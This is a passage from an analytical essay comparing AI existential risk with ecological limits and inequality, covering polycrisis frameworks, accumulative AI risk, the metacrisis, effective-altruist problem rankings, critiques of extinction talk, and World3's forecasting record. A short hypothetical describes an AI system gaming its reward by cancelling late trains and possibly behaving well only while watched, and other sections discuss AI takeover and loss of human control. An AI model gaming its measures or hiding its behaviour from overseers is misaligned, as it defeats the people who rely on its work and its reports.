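| Amplification | The process that makes the damage much larger than the direct impact | A ship stuck in the Suez Canal in 2021, which cost billions of dollars in trade |
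| Latent risk | A danger that becomes active only if conditions change | Sudden warming if people cooled the planet with particles in the upper air and then stopped |

Climate change and AI are separate hazards in this scheme, but they affect the same world. Arnscheidt and colleagues identify three trends that make that world more vulnerable to large shocks of many kinds: it is becoming more connected, less diverse and more dependent on technology that no single person understands. They illustrate the effect of connection with a borrowed example of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

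The two hazards might combine in the food system. A few grains, companies and countries dominate production, and farms are beginning to rely on AI. Suppose a drought ruins one of the main crops. Governments restrict exports, which usually pushes prices up further. Poor importing countries face hunger and unrest, and their officials have little time for cyber security or AI regulation. Then a fault in widely used farm software damages the next harvest. Countries might have coped with either event alone. Lawrence and colleagues, whose work on polycrisis Arnscheidt and colleagues draw on, would call the drought a slow stress that makes the system unstable and the software fault a trigger that pushes it into crisis. The roles could be reversed, with years of AI-driven unemployment as the stress and a heatwave as the trigger.

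This makes interaction between AI and ecological damage plausible, but it doesn't show that the interaction is large. Arnscheidt and colleagues call their scheme a simple conceptual framework, not a complete causal model. They also think that nobody can list all the possible outcomes of such a complex system, let alone give each a probability. As they point out, research on how risks emerge from the global system has focused on climate change and rarely covered AI, so the evidence for extending this view to AI is thin. Connections can also reduce harm. A country whose harvest fails can buy grain abroad, so trade protects against small shocks even if it spreads large ones.

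The better argument for a link may be that climate change could make it harder for humanity to rebuild after some other catastrophe. Industrial societies have also burned most of the easily reached fossil fuels, which might prevent survivors from industrialising again, although they could salvage metal from ruined cities. A catastrophe counts as existential only if humanity can't recover, so ecological damage could make an otherwise survivable AI disaster existential, though it would make no difference if AI killed everyone.

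Arnscheidt and colleagues also trace such hazards to competition between firms and states, in which behaviour that helps one of them succeed can endanger everyone. This resembles Pueyo's account of selection, but includes power and military strategy as well as profit. The actors differ from case to case. Seventy-eight fossil fuel producers account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, nine states hold nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies lead AI development. Similar incentives don't guarantee a shared remedy, since a rule that restrains an oil company may have no effect on an AI laboratory.

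### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a decisive moment. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, even says that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes both a decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and an accumulative one. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI harms weaken institutions, markets and trust until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

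Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor but the total changes the climate. Her method comes from systems analysis, the same tradition that produced World3. She traces how a disturbance starts, spreads along connections, grows through feedback and pushes a whole system into a different state. In one of her feedback loops, a government uses AI to watch its citizens, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance, which weakens democracy further.

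Her main illustration is a story set in 2040 about problems that had each looked manageable by themselves. Fabricated evidence has made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories with little expertise design deadlier pathogens. Surveillance has become normal in democracies too. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new ones have not appeared in large numbers.

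Bales regards Kasirzadeh's work as complementary to his, and their models largely agree. They differ on the outcome: Bales's harms can end in a dictatorship or a takeover that leaves a functioning order in place, whereas Kasirzadeh describes collapse. Her model gives ecological stress a larger possible role, because outside events can trigger the collapse of a weakened society, but ecological stress isn't one of her main causes either. She lists the energy used to train AI among its social risks, but builds her scenario around manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights.

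If Kasirzadeh is right, the quarrel between people who worry about extinction and people who worry about present harms rests partly on the mistaken belief that the two concerns are separate. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that his existential concerns are different from the ethical concerns of Timnit Gebru, a critic of AI's present harms. On the accumulative hypothesis, some of the harms Gebru warns about could together become existential, though Kasirzadeh doesn't say that all of them would. The two hypotheses are also compatible, since gradual damage could make a decisive takeover easier, as in Bales's last route.

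Kasirzadeh's argument depends on a threshold beyond which society can't recover, but she leaves locating it to others. Without some idea of where it lies, nobody can tell a society close to collapse from one going through a bad decade. Democracies have lived through mass unemployment and wartime propaganda, and an advocate of the accumulative view needs to explain why such harms would be harder to reverse when AI causes them.

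### The metacrisis

Writers on the metacrisis ask why so many dangers have arisen together. Nate Hagens, a former college professor who hosts The Great Simplification, a podcast on energy and ecology, came to the question through oil depletion. Daniel Schmachtenberger, probably the best-known theorist of the metacrisis, came to it through existential risk. The two combined their accounts in a long conversation in 2023.

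Hagens calls the world economy a "superorganism". People organise themselves into families, firms and states that seek profit, and profits add up to GDP. Producing GDP takes energy, materials and technology. Nobody plans the economy as a whole, because societies let markets direct it, and market prices leave out most of the damage it does. Banks create money when they lend, but not the money to pay the interest, so borrowers as a group need the economy to keep growing. The economy is using up the fossil fuels, groundwater and minerals it depends on far faster than they accumulated.

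The word is a metaphor, and it can mislead. Describing an economy as if it had an appetite makes it easy to forget the people who make the decisions. Arnscheidt and colleagues give a similar warning about their own use of "global system", saying that they don't mean to excuse particular companies, states or people.

Schmachtenberger argues that the better people become at reaching narrow goals, the more damage they can do to whatever those goals leave out. An organisation that sets out to end hunger, for example, may have to report how many people it fed this year. Its staff may mean no harm, but they can succeed by that measure while the fertiliser and pesticides used to grow the food damage soil, rivers and pollinating insects. The organisation may lose its funding if it puts protecting the environment first.

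Competition makes it hard to refuse a powerful technology. In a simplified history, Schmachtenberger imagines a people who refuse the plough because they won't castrate and whip the animals that pull it. Their neighbours adopt the plough, grow more food, raise more children and win the wars. Once a technology gives a competitive advantage, everyone has to adopt it or something equally powerful.

AI accelerates all of this. Hagens compares it to the turbo button in a video game. It makes processes more efficient, which leads people to consume more (the rebound effect). In his note to the episode, *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism*, he writes that the environmental risk extends well beyond the energy and materials the machines need. A data centre that ran entirely on clean power could still help an oil company find oil or a retailer sell more clothes.

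Three years later, in *A Country of Geniuses*, Hagens (2026) replied to an essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic likened powerful AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Hagens accepts much of what Amodei says about the dangers, and adds a point he learned from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers on AI risk, that developers grow their systems through training and only partly understand what results. He complains that the essay barely covers energy, water, materials or ecological limits. Hagens reports that Amodei's hopeful future includes GDP growth of 10–20% a year, which would double an economy every four to seven years, and he doubts that this is physically possible. He also thinks that the larger alignment problem lies in courts, regulators, company boards and security agencies, because most harm comes from bad incentives and captured institutions, not from a lack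 of intelligence.

Hagens also suspects that governments have no real choice about pursuing AI. Because they can't repay their debts by ordinary means, they may be betting that AI will raise productivity before creditors lose faith. This would tie the AI race directly to an economy that must grow, but Hagens calls the idea speculation and supports it mainly with what he heard about discussions at Davos.

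The central claim is that AI brings ecological limits closer if people go on using it to produce and consume more, and if efficiency doesn't improve faster than that growth. Supporters of decoupling reject the second condition. The plough story is also incomplete, because groups sometimes agree to restrain themselves. Hagens wants agreements on AI comparable to nuclear treaties, which would make little sense if competition always prevented restraint.

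### What AI governance researchers took from it

Few researchers in AI governance have engaged with the metacrisis. An exception is Jonah Wilberg, who gave a talk, *Metacrisis and AI governance* (2025), and compared the two fields at greater length in a post, *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*. One reader who commented on the post found the approach "fresh and underexplored" and was surprised that so few people in AI had heard of it, though this is only one comment, from a sympathetic reader.

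Wilberg found that much of the metacrisis writers' theory was already familiar to researchers in AI governance. These researchers agree that AI is an especially prominent risk, that it can worsen others such as war, and that competition, such as the race between AI companies, can push everyone towards a result nobody wants. They often call this last problem Moloch, after an essay popular among people interested in AI safety.

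He thought three other ideas could change what researchers work on. The first is to study how AI affects environmental destruction and conflict between great powers, and how those affect AI. The second is that civilisation is misaligned with human values, so aligning AI would also require changes to markets and political institutions. The third starts from Schmachtenberger's view that the world is drifting towards two bad outcomes, either disaster caused by failures to cooperate or governments that prevent disaster through surveillance and authoritarian control. He calls the escape from both a "third attractor" (an attractor is a state towards which a system tends to move). It would require cooperation without excessive central power, and he points to Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy as a start.

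The pair of bad outcomes, failure to cooperate and authoritarianism, has the clearest practical use of these ideas. Wilberg argues that AI governance has concentrated on preventing failure to cooperate, and that giving authoritarianism equal attention would mean more work on AI-enabled coups and on tools that help citizens deliberate. Researchers can act on this argument without accepting any claims about the superorganism.

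The claim that civilisation as such is misaligned is much harder to assess. Schmachtenberger supports it with the ecological collapse of societies such as the Maya, the decline in health after people took up farming, and the long history of wars over resources. But a list of failures can't establish so general a claim, and standard works on AI governance hold that industrial society has on balance improved human life. He replies that longer lives have not been better ones and that such accounts leave out growing global risks. His examples are also a problem for post-growth economists, because if the fault began with farming, long before governments pursued GDP growth, abandoning growth as a national goal would not fix it.

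Writers also disagree about which fault the crises share. Wilberg's overview, *Metacrisis*, cites Lane and van der Leeuw, who had earlier traced the financial, energy and climate crises to the way society organises innovation. Market incentives, competition between states, narrow goals and innovation policy are different causes and would need different remedies. A theory is hard to prove wrong if its supporters can choose any of these causes after the event.

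### What a testable version would state

The claim that everything interacts does not by itself rule out any outcome, because almost any two events in a connected world have some effect on each other. If AI regulation weakens after a flood, a proponent can say that the flood exhausted the government, and if regulation becomes stricter, that the flood made officials take risk seriously.

A useful claim that crises interact would specify two dangers, the direction of the effect, its approximate size and how the harm is measured. The measure matters because the same losses can count as an interaction on one scale and not on another. Suppose a region's hospitals normally lose 100 hours of service a year, and a flood or a cyberattack alone raises this to 200. If the two effects simply add up, a year with both should bring 300 lost hours. If the true figure is 400, the harms have interacted by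 Bales's definition, since they caused 300 extra hours together and a total of 200 separately. Someone who measures proportional change would see no interaction, because each event doubled the losses.

*Hosting is not capturing* suggests measuring in advance how far a country depends on a few partners or chokepoints and how well it can adapt when one of them fails. Researchers might then predict that when a natural disaster has filled a country's emergency services beyond a stated level, a cyberattack of a given size will keep its hospitals offline at least 50% longer than in a similar country without a disaster. If they compared enough cases and found no difference, the claim would fail. The stated level is important because a health service with spare beds may cope with two emergencies as easily as one. Defenders of the claim would have to set that level beforehand, or they could explain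 away every failure by saying that capacity hadn't yet run out.

*Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries* (2025) takes a more formal approach, linking political and social events to the nine planetary boundaries through a table of numbers, R, that describes how strongly they are coupled. If the numbers are close to zero, crises have little effect on the planet. A theory of AI and ecology could take the same form, with one number for the effect of cheaper AI on carbon emissions, for example, and another for the effect of crop failures on AI oversight. Researchers would have to estimate these numbers from data and accept that some might be zero or negative.

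Such tests can check individual links at an ordinary scale, but whether a chain of links would end in extinction will remain a matter of judgment. The tests would still help people decide what to work on. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10% in calm conditions and 11% under severe ecological stress, removing the stress would lower the risk by only one percentage point, while halving the baseline risk would lower it by at least five. If the stress instead raised the chance to 30%, environmental repair would be one of the most valuable forms of AI safety work. Neither Bales nor Arnscheidt and colleagues give an estimate that would distinguish these cases.

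## The case for keeping the agendas apart

Two groups that agree on little else want to keep AI risk, ecological limits and inequality apart. One group is most concerned about the danger of human extinction from AI. It consists mostly of AI safety researchers and members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. The other group is most concerned about the harm that people and the environment already suffer, and doubts that AI will drive humanity extinct.

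### Why extinction might come first

In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours compares two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone, to explain why future generations change the ranking. If only people alive today count, the second war is about 1% worse. But the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. At one generation a century, 100 million years would contain a million generations, which could exist only if some people survived. On this view, even a century of terrible climate damage resembles the first war, because civilisation would continue and could recover.

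Bostrom (2013) argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that, on many theories of value, even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability). He drew from this the "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He saw a moral case for prioritising such reductions in risk over every other global public good.

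People who give little weight to future generations can reject this argument, although extinction would also kill everyone alive. People who doubt that the future will be good can reject it too, and 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) accepts that such doubts are a reason to do more about present suffering. Using the argument to rank AI against other problems also requires an estimate of how likely extinction is.

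The case for keeping the agendas apart still allows some concern about inequality, since 80,000 Hours counts dictators' use of AI to concentrate power as one of the highest-ranked dangers. On this view, inequality matters most if it becomes so extreme that nobody can undo it.

### A sustainable trajectory

Bostrom also challenged a central idea of the ecological agenda. Sustainability usually means a state that a society could maintain indefinitely, such as the constant population and capital that Meadows and colleagues proposed. Bostrom suggested aiming instead for a sustainable trajectory, a course of development that can lead to a long and good future even if no stage of it could last.

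A family might live on its savings for three years while one parent trains as a nurse. The family may be on a sustainable trajectory even though its way of life is not a sustainable state, since the money will run out. Similarly, a society might be right to use up a finite fuel if doing so lets it develop the technology that replaces it.

A society that has stopped growing could still be in danger. If it ran a 1% risk of extinction each century, its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, however carefully it managed its soil and water. To improve its odds, it would have to reduce the risk, perhaps with technology it doesn't yet have.

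Defenders of limits to growth can reply that society, unlike the family, doesn't know how long its course will take. If the savings run out in the second year, the family has neither money nor a nurse. Overshoot makes the gamble worse, because it can damage the soil and fisheries a poorer society would have to live on. Bostrom's idea doesn't necessarily favour fast growth either. He thinks the largest existential risks come from human activity and future technologies, so a sustainable trajectory might include a long delay before anyone builds a superintelligence.

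### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Extinction could be the worst possible outcome and still be the wrong thing for a particular person to work on, if thousands of others already do or if nobody can do anything about it. Effective altruists therefore compare problems by three factors. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines them so that they multiply to give the quantity of interest:

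good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

- Scale is the good done by solving each 1% of the problem.
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the percentage of the problem that people would solve for each 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage that one extra dollar adds to existing resources.

Suppose people spend $10 million a year on one problem and $1 trillion on another, and doubling the money would solve a tenth of either. An extra $1 million adds 10% to the smaller budget and solves about 1% of the first problem. The same sum adds 0.0001% to the larger budget and solves about 0.00001% of the second. The second problem would have to be 100,000 times as large as the first for the two donations to do equal good.

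80,000 Hours scores problems on scale, neglectedness and tractability, and two extra points on any factor mean ten times the effect. On neglectedness, a field with 1,000 full-time staff scores 6, and one that receives $100 billion a year scores 0. The charity estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and in 2024 it put annual climate finance at $1.265 trillion. AI therefore scores about 6 and climate change 0, so climate change would have to be a thousand times ahead on scale and tractability combined to rank equally. But much of that climate money is ordinary investment. If only philanthropy counts, which 80,000 Hours puts at $6–10 billion a year, the gap shrinks to about a hundredfold.

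In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its list of most pressing problems. Besides funding, it cited a fall in projected warming by 2100, from about 3.9°C under the policies of 2014 to about 2.7°C, due to stronger policies and cheaper technology. It also judged climate change much less likely than AI, pandemics or nuclear war to cause extinction.

It still expects climate change to kill millions of people and wants more money spent on preventing it. This is consistent with the ranking, which applies to the next dollar or the next career, given what everyone else already does. If everyone followed the ranking, the neglected problems would soon stop being neglected. This has begun to happen with existential risk. Philanthropists have given hundreds of millions of dollars to institutions in the field, according to *Democratising Risk*.

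The scores are also very rough. *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that, in the 2016 scores, AI risk came out more than a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world. Small differences in several guesses can change such a figure a lot.

The ranking also assumes that the economy will keep growing, which many supporters of the ecological agenda reject. In the most pessimistic economic forecasts, climate change reduces world GDP by 30%. 80,000 Hours replies that at 2.5% growth a year, people will be six times as rich in 75 years, and a 30% loss would still leave them 4.2 times as rich as today. But if limits to growth hold output flat, the same loss would leave them 30% poorer than today.

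How broadly a problem is defined also affects its score. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, as malaria does against global health, and that someone could exploit this by redefining a problem. A joint framing scores worse for this reason alone. If a trillion dollars of climate finance is counted together with the work of 1,000 alignment researchers, the combined problem no longer looks neglected, even though the number of alignment researchers hasn't changed.

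Interactions between dangers are harder to score. *Does climate change deserve more attention within EA* argued in 2019 that climate change is probably not an existential risk itself but may multiply others. The usual reply, which *Climate change problem profile* also made, is that people should work on those other risks directly. One of its readers wanted to hear more about why direct work is better. Whether it is better depends on how much ecological stress adds to the danger from AI, which nobody has measured.

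### Alignment under any economic system

Even an economy that had given up growth would need to solve the technical problem of alignment. Engineers at a publicly owned railway in such an economy might train an AI system to run the timetable and reward it for reducing the number of late trains. The system could learn to cancel any train that is running late, since a cancelled train never arrives late. The service would get worse because the engineers had chosen a poor measure, even though nobody was seeking profit or growth.

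If an AI system cancelled trains to meet its target, passengers would notice. A more capable system might find tricks that nobody notices, or behave well only while its engineers were watching. Under different owners, the engineers would still have to work out how to specify what people want and how to check what the system has learned. This is a good reason for some researchers to specialise in alignment and leave economics to others.

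Economics still matters, because the same technical problem can receive more time and care in one economy than in another. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, also objects that people who talk about alignment assume the challenge is "technical rather than political". Even if a system were perfectly obedient, someone would still have to decide whom it should obey. In Pueyo's thought experiment, engineers have solved alignment, but people still come to harm. Solving alignment could therefore be essential to safety but not sufficient for it.

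### Pausing AI and shrinking the economy

Some effective altruists think their movement has dismissed the ecological agenda without a proper hearing. In an online debate, one of them compared the argument that nobody can stop AI development with the argument that no rich country can shrink its economy. Both have the form "this is good, and stopping it is impossible anyway". The writer complained that effective altruists object when people use that argument to dismiss the dangers of AI, but many of them use it to dismiss degrowth.

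The writer also argued, in the movement's own terms, that ecological collapse could be an existential risk because it could permanently limit what humanity achieves, even though it clearly wouldn't kill everyone. A search of the site where the debate took place found 22 results for degrowth and 5,287 for AI.

Another participant replied that arguments of the same form can still have different conclusions. Someone could consistently believe that AI is dangerous and a pause is feasible, but that ecological limits are distant and degrowth would do great harm. Almost all the work in assessing such arguments is finding out whether their premises are true, and facts about AI are of little help in judging whether degrowth is feasible.

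The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, which was about unequal scrutiny. The search results are weak evidence of unfairness, since people may write little about an idea they have already examined and rejected. Critics in the debate pointed to earlier articles against degrowth. But if effective altruists think political difficulty is a poor reason to ignore AI risk, they should be equally suspicious of it as a reason to ignore ecological risk.

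The participants then argued about the premises. An opponent of degrowth calculated that sharing world income equally would give each person about $10,000 a year, below the US poverty line. Defenders answered that degrowth is meant for rich countries and doesn't require poverty for everyone.

They also disagreed about the energy return on energy invested (EROI), which is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy needed to build and run it. The share left over for the rest of society is:

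1 − 1/EROI

A fall in energy return on investment (EROI) from 20 to 10 reduces the share of energy society keeps from 95% to 90%, but a fall from 4 to 2 reduces it from 75% to 50%. The writer who had defended degrowth feared that solar and wind power, once storage was included, would bring society too close to the low EROIs at which this share drops steeply. An opponent thought solar was well within the useful range and expected storage to become cheaper. Engineers can investigate that disagreement, and their answer would matter to the debate over degrowth whatever happened with AI.

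### Putting present harms first

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, objected soon afterwards in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They accepted that flawed AI in charge of weapons could kill millions and that a superintelligence could cause human extinction. But they thought extinction by a superintelligence was too unlikely to rank with climate change, which they called a real danger to civilisation.

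One species can drive another extinct by competing for its resources, by hunting it, or by changing its climate or habitat. Richards and colleagues argued that AI was not in a position to do any of these by itself. People provide its electricity, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive, just as people have reason to keep the plants that make their oxygen. It could do without people only if machines ran the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories. Richards and colleagues called the steps towards such an economy "checkpoints" because each would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene.

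They also rejected Rollo's premise that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. Superior intelligence therefore isn't necessary for causing extinctions, but the example also supports Rollo's point that a species can destroy others simply by expanding.

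An AI's dependence on human labour would also protect people less than it might seem. Farmers depend on chickens, and about 24 billion chickens are alive on farms at any time, most in conditions nobody would choose. An AI that needed human labour might keep people alive but give them no say over their future. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could begin while people were still doing useful physical work.

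Richards and colleagues compare the case for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no other concern can compete. This is a fair objection to anyone who lets vast numbers of future people outweigh a minute probability, as Bostrom nearly does in his claim about small reductions in risk. It is much weaker against 80,000 Hours, which thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century could be several per cent or more. A risk that large is worth avoiding on ordinary grounds, just as a 5% chance of a crash is reason enough to stay off a plane.

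They also describe a practical drawback. Governments pass a limited number of laws, and researchers can't study every danger at once. Measures against extinction could also obstruct other goals. A ban on publishing powerful models might keep dangerous people from getting them, but it would make AI harder for outsiders to inspect and could protect monopolies. In that case, the two agendas would conflict even with unlimited time and money.

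O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, regards talk of superintelligence as a strategy for gaining power. Executives who warn of catastrophe while building the technology present themselves as the only people able to prevent it. Meanwhile, software directs warehouse workers' movements and monitors their toilet breaks, and poorly paid moderators in the global South look at images of abuse all day. He also accuses Elon Musk's AI company of polluting the air of Boxtown, a largely Black working-class district of Memphis. Such pollution is both an environmental harm and an inequality, so O'Sullivan joins those two concerns and leaves out only extinction. He praises technologists who design low-power AI to stay within ecological limits.

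His account of motives can explain why some companies like to talk about extinction, but it can't show that they are wrong, because a company can profit from a warning that is true.

### A review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the arguments of researchers who write about losing control of AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for work that combined AI with terms such as "human extinction". They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates and read the available abstracts of the remaining 188. This left 110 papers to read closely, of which they dropped 29 that didn't meet their criteria.

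At least two of the three reviewers read each of the final 81 papers. They recorded how each paper defined AI and linked it to existential risk, how it dealt with time and probability, and which material, economic and political conditions it discussed.

Many papers defined AI by comparing it with humans, often through games and benchmarks, and drew conclusions about general ability from narrow tests. A considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness or similar mental states, usually without evidence that a machine could have them. The papers often moved from AI to AGI without clearly defining it. Many gave dates or probabilities, which Bareis and colleagues think make speculation look like measurement.

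Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, energy, investment and institutions that advanced AI would require. Among the exceptions, Thorstad argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow AI down. Leggett compared an uncontrollable AI to a corporate market system whose only goal is a return on capital, an argument very close to Pueyo's.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible dangers that policymakers must put first. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that many academic papers leave important premises undefended. A poorly defended premise can still be true. The review also gives no count for most of its findings, so readers can't tell whether "many" means 20 papers or 60.

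Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their database search didn't cover every publication or viewpoint, and they cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Their sample therefore misses many of the arguments that AI safety researchers rely on, and it includes nothing published in 2025 or 2026. They also call the investor Marc Andreessen an accelerationist but say his political ties helped bring existential risk into US policymaking, which blurs two opposing camps.

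The best argument for keeping the agendas apart supports more contact between them. Studying how advanced AI depends on energy, minerals and capital would be the kind of work that ecological writers such as Hagens have asked for.

### What progress in AI has changed

Some of this scepticism rested on the weaknesses of AI at the time. Richards and colleagues noted that models invented falsehoods and failed at important logical inferences, and they placed extinction in the distant future. Models still make things up, but they have become far better at reasoning, mathematics and programming. 80,000 Hours reports that the field has moved even faster than the organisation had expected in 2016. Those early failures therefore no longer support the view that powerful AI is remote.

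Thorstad's forecast also looks weaker, since AI has so far kept improving quickly, although physical limits could still slow it later. Companies now use AI for a large amount of real programming, which makes its abilities harder to dismiss as success at artificial games. But the warning from Bareis and colleagues against inferring general intelligence from a test score still holds.

Even with better software, AI still depends on people to mine copper, repair power lines and build chip factories. This dependence gives people chances to stop AI development, but it protects humanity only if they use those chances, and companies in a race have reasons to continue.

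Progress in ability is also weak evidence of what a very capable system would pursue, so it doesn't settle whether such a system would turn against people. It hasn't shown that AI is conscious, but consciousness matters less than the review implies. A chess program can win without knowing that it is playing, and the main arguments about loss of control don't require awareness either.

The claim that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms is about human attention, so testing it requires experiments on people. Warehouse workers and content moderators would still be harmed just as much if AI stopped improving.

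### Where the two groups agree

Neither group wants to treat every danger as one problem, because time, money and attention are limited. Despite their disagreement, they also share several practical views. 80,000 Hours wants more spending on climate change, and Richards and colleagues want some research on existential risk to continue, especially work on detecting manipulation by AI systems. Both fear what authoritarian governments could do with AI. Richards and colleagues expect everyone to agree that autonomous AI should not be part of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

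Even O'Sullivan, the harshest critic of superintelligence talk, suggests requiring developers to show that their systems are safe before releasing them, and setting international limits on the most dangerous AI research. The Bloomington resolution, motivated by fear of extinction, demanded something similar. A legislator who shares that fear and one who cares mainly about warehouse workers could vote for the same safety law without agreeing on which danger is greater.

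## How large and how near each danger is

Nobody can yet check how likely AI or ecological damage is to end in catastrophe, but the ecological side at least has World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, which is old enough to compare with events. Economists attacked the model from the start.

### Nordhaus against World3

In 1973 William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, published a critique called *World dynamics: measurement without data*. It mainly criticised an earlier model by Jay Forrester, the engineer whose method the World3 team used. But Ugo Bardi, who wrote a book defending World3, says the attack clearly extended to *The Limits to Growth*.

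Nordhaus summed up his complaints in an interview for Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974). Forrester had assumed that population grows faster as people get richer, whereas almost every study found the opposite. He had left out technical progress, although output per unit of input had risen by 1.5–3% a year for a century. His model also assumed that scarcity wouldn't change prices, make firms economise or lead governments to act.

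When the World3 team published an update in 1992, Nordhaus replied in *Lethal Model 2* (1992) by working out what their argument needed. He took a standard model in which output depends on labour, capital, land and natural resources. The amount of land is fixed, and each year people use up a constant fraction of the resources that remain. Without technical progress, output per person must fall. It rises only if

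h > (s_T + s_R)·n + s_R·μ

Here h is the yearly rate of technical progress, s_T and s_R are the shares of land and natural resources in output, n is population growth, and μ is the fraction of remaining resources used each year. Nordhaus set both shares at 10%, n at 1% and μ at 0.5%, so technical progress has to exceed 0.25% a year for output per person to grow. In rich countries, technical progress had run at 1–2%. With these numbers, output per person shrinks by about 0.3% a year if technology doesn't improve and grows by about 0.9% a year if it improves by 1%.

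This calculation assumes that firms can always make up for a scarce resource by using more of something else. Nordhaus listed four "lethal conditions" that would bring stagnation or decline if technology didn't improve in the right way:

- Production cannot do without some exhaustible resource.
- Food production cannot do without land.
- Population grows whenever incomes rise above subsistence.
- A pollutant accumulates in fixed proportion to output and becomes catastrophic above some threshold.

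He illustrated the pollution condition with carbon dioxide. If a doubling of its concentration were catastrophic, and emissions per unit of output could never fall, world output could have risen only slightly above its 1992 level. He didn't claim that either premise was true, and emissions per unit of output have fallen since. But he accepted that even a perfect market couldn't prevent decline if one of the conditions held, because prices can signal a shortage without ending it. He concluded that the dispute is about facts, such as how easily firms can replace scarce inputs and how fast technology saves resources.

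The world's food supply per person rose in the three decades after 1994, contrary to the model's baseline run in the 1992 update. In that run, food production per person peaked in 1994 and fell by 40% over the same period.

### Comparing the curves with data

Graham Turner compared the original scenarios with data several times between 2008 and 2014 and found that the world was following the standard run, also called "business as usual". In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington repeated the comparison with a later version of World3. She compared four scenarios with data on ten variables, including population, food and pollution. A scenario counted as the closest fit for a variable only if both its level and its rate of change were near the data.

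| Scenario | Added assumptions | What follows | Variables for which it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | None | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Also exceptionally fast technical progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilised world | Also a change of values and priorities from 2002 | No collapse | 3 |

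The counts add up to more than ten because scenarios often tied. For two variables, no scenario fitted well enough. A scenario that ends in collapse and one that ends in a moderate decline did about equally well. The stabilised world did worst. It assumes a change of priorities in 2002 that never happened, yet its levels were still within about 20% of the data for most variables. A close fit is therefore weak evidence for the other scenarios' assumptions.

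The scenarios also match the data less well on trends than on levels. In Herrington's figures for the latest five-year interval, food per person in all four scenarios moved in the opposite direction from the data.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) adjusted 35 of the model's parameters, such as the lifetime of machinery, to fit eight sets of data covering up to 50 years. Their program tried a range of values for one parameter, kept the best, moved on to the next, and repeated the cycle until the fit stopped improving. The total error was 18% lower than with business as usual. The adjusted model collapses between 2024 and 2030, again because resources run out.

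The overall fit improved, but the error for human welfare doubled. The delay before persistent pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. An algorithm that can change so many parameters may improve the overall fit by choosing values that make no sense individually. Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed better combinations.

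Nebel and colleagues also warn against relying on the date. Whether the model collapses from depletion or pollution depends on the two sectors with the poorest data, for which they had to use fossil fuel consumption and carbon dioxide levels as stand-ins. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a commentary on their work, notes that their curve implied a large slump by 2025 and that vehicle production did not follow the curve. Vehicles are only one industry, though, and the period Nebel and colleagues gave runs to 2030.

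Even a perfect fit up to the turning point would not show whether a collapse or a levelling-off follows. Suppose someone thinks a levelling-off is twice as likely as a collapse, and both theories predict the same growth until 2020. Data from before 2020 are then equally probable under either theory, so after seeing them she should still think a levelling-off twice as likely. The theories differ over what people do when resources become scarce or pollution severe, and history before the peak contains little evidence of that. World3 holds the links between its variables constant, but Nebel and colleagues expect a society in crisis to change those links, so they regard the model as valid only while the curves are rising.

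World3's good record still counts against the old claim that the model had already failed by 1990, and it shows that the world spent decades on a path from which an overshoot was possible. A more direct test would measure the things Nordhaus listed, such as how far farmers can replace land with other inputs.

### From collapse to extinction

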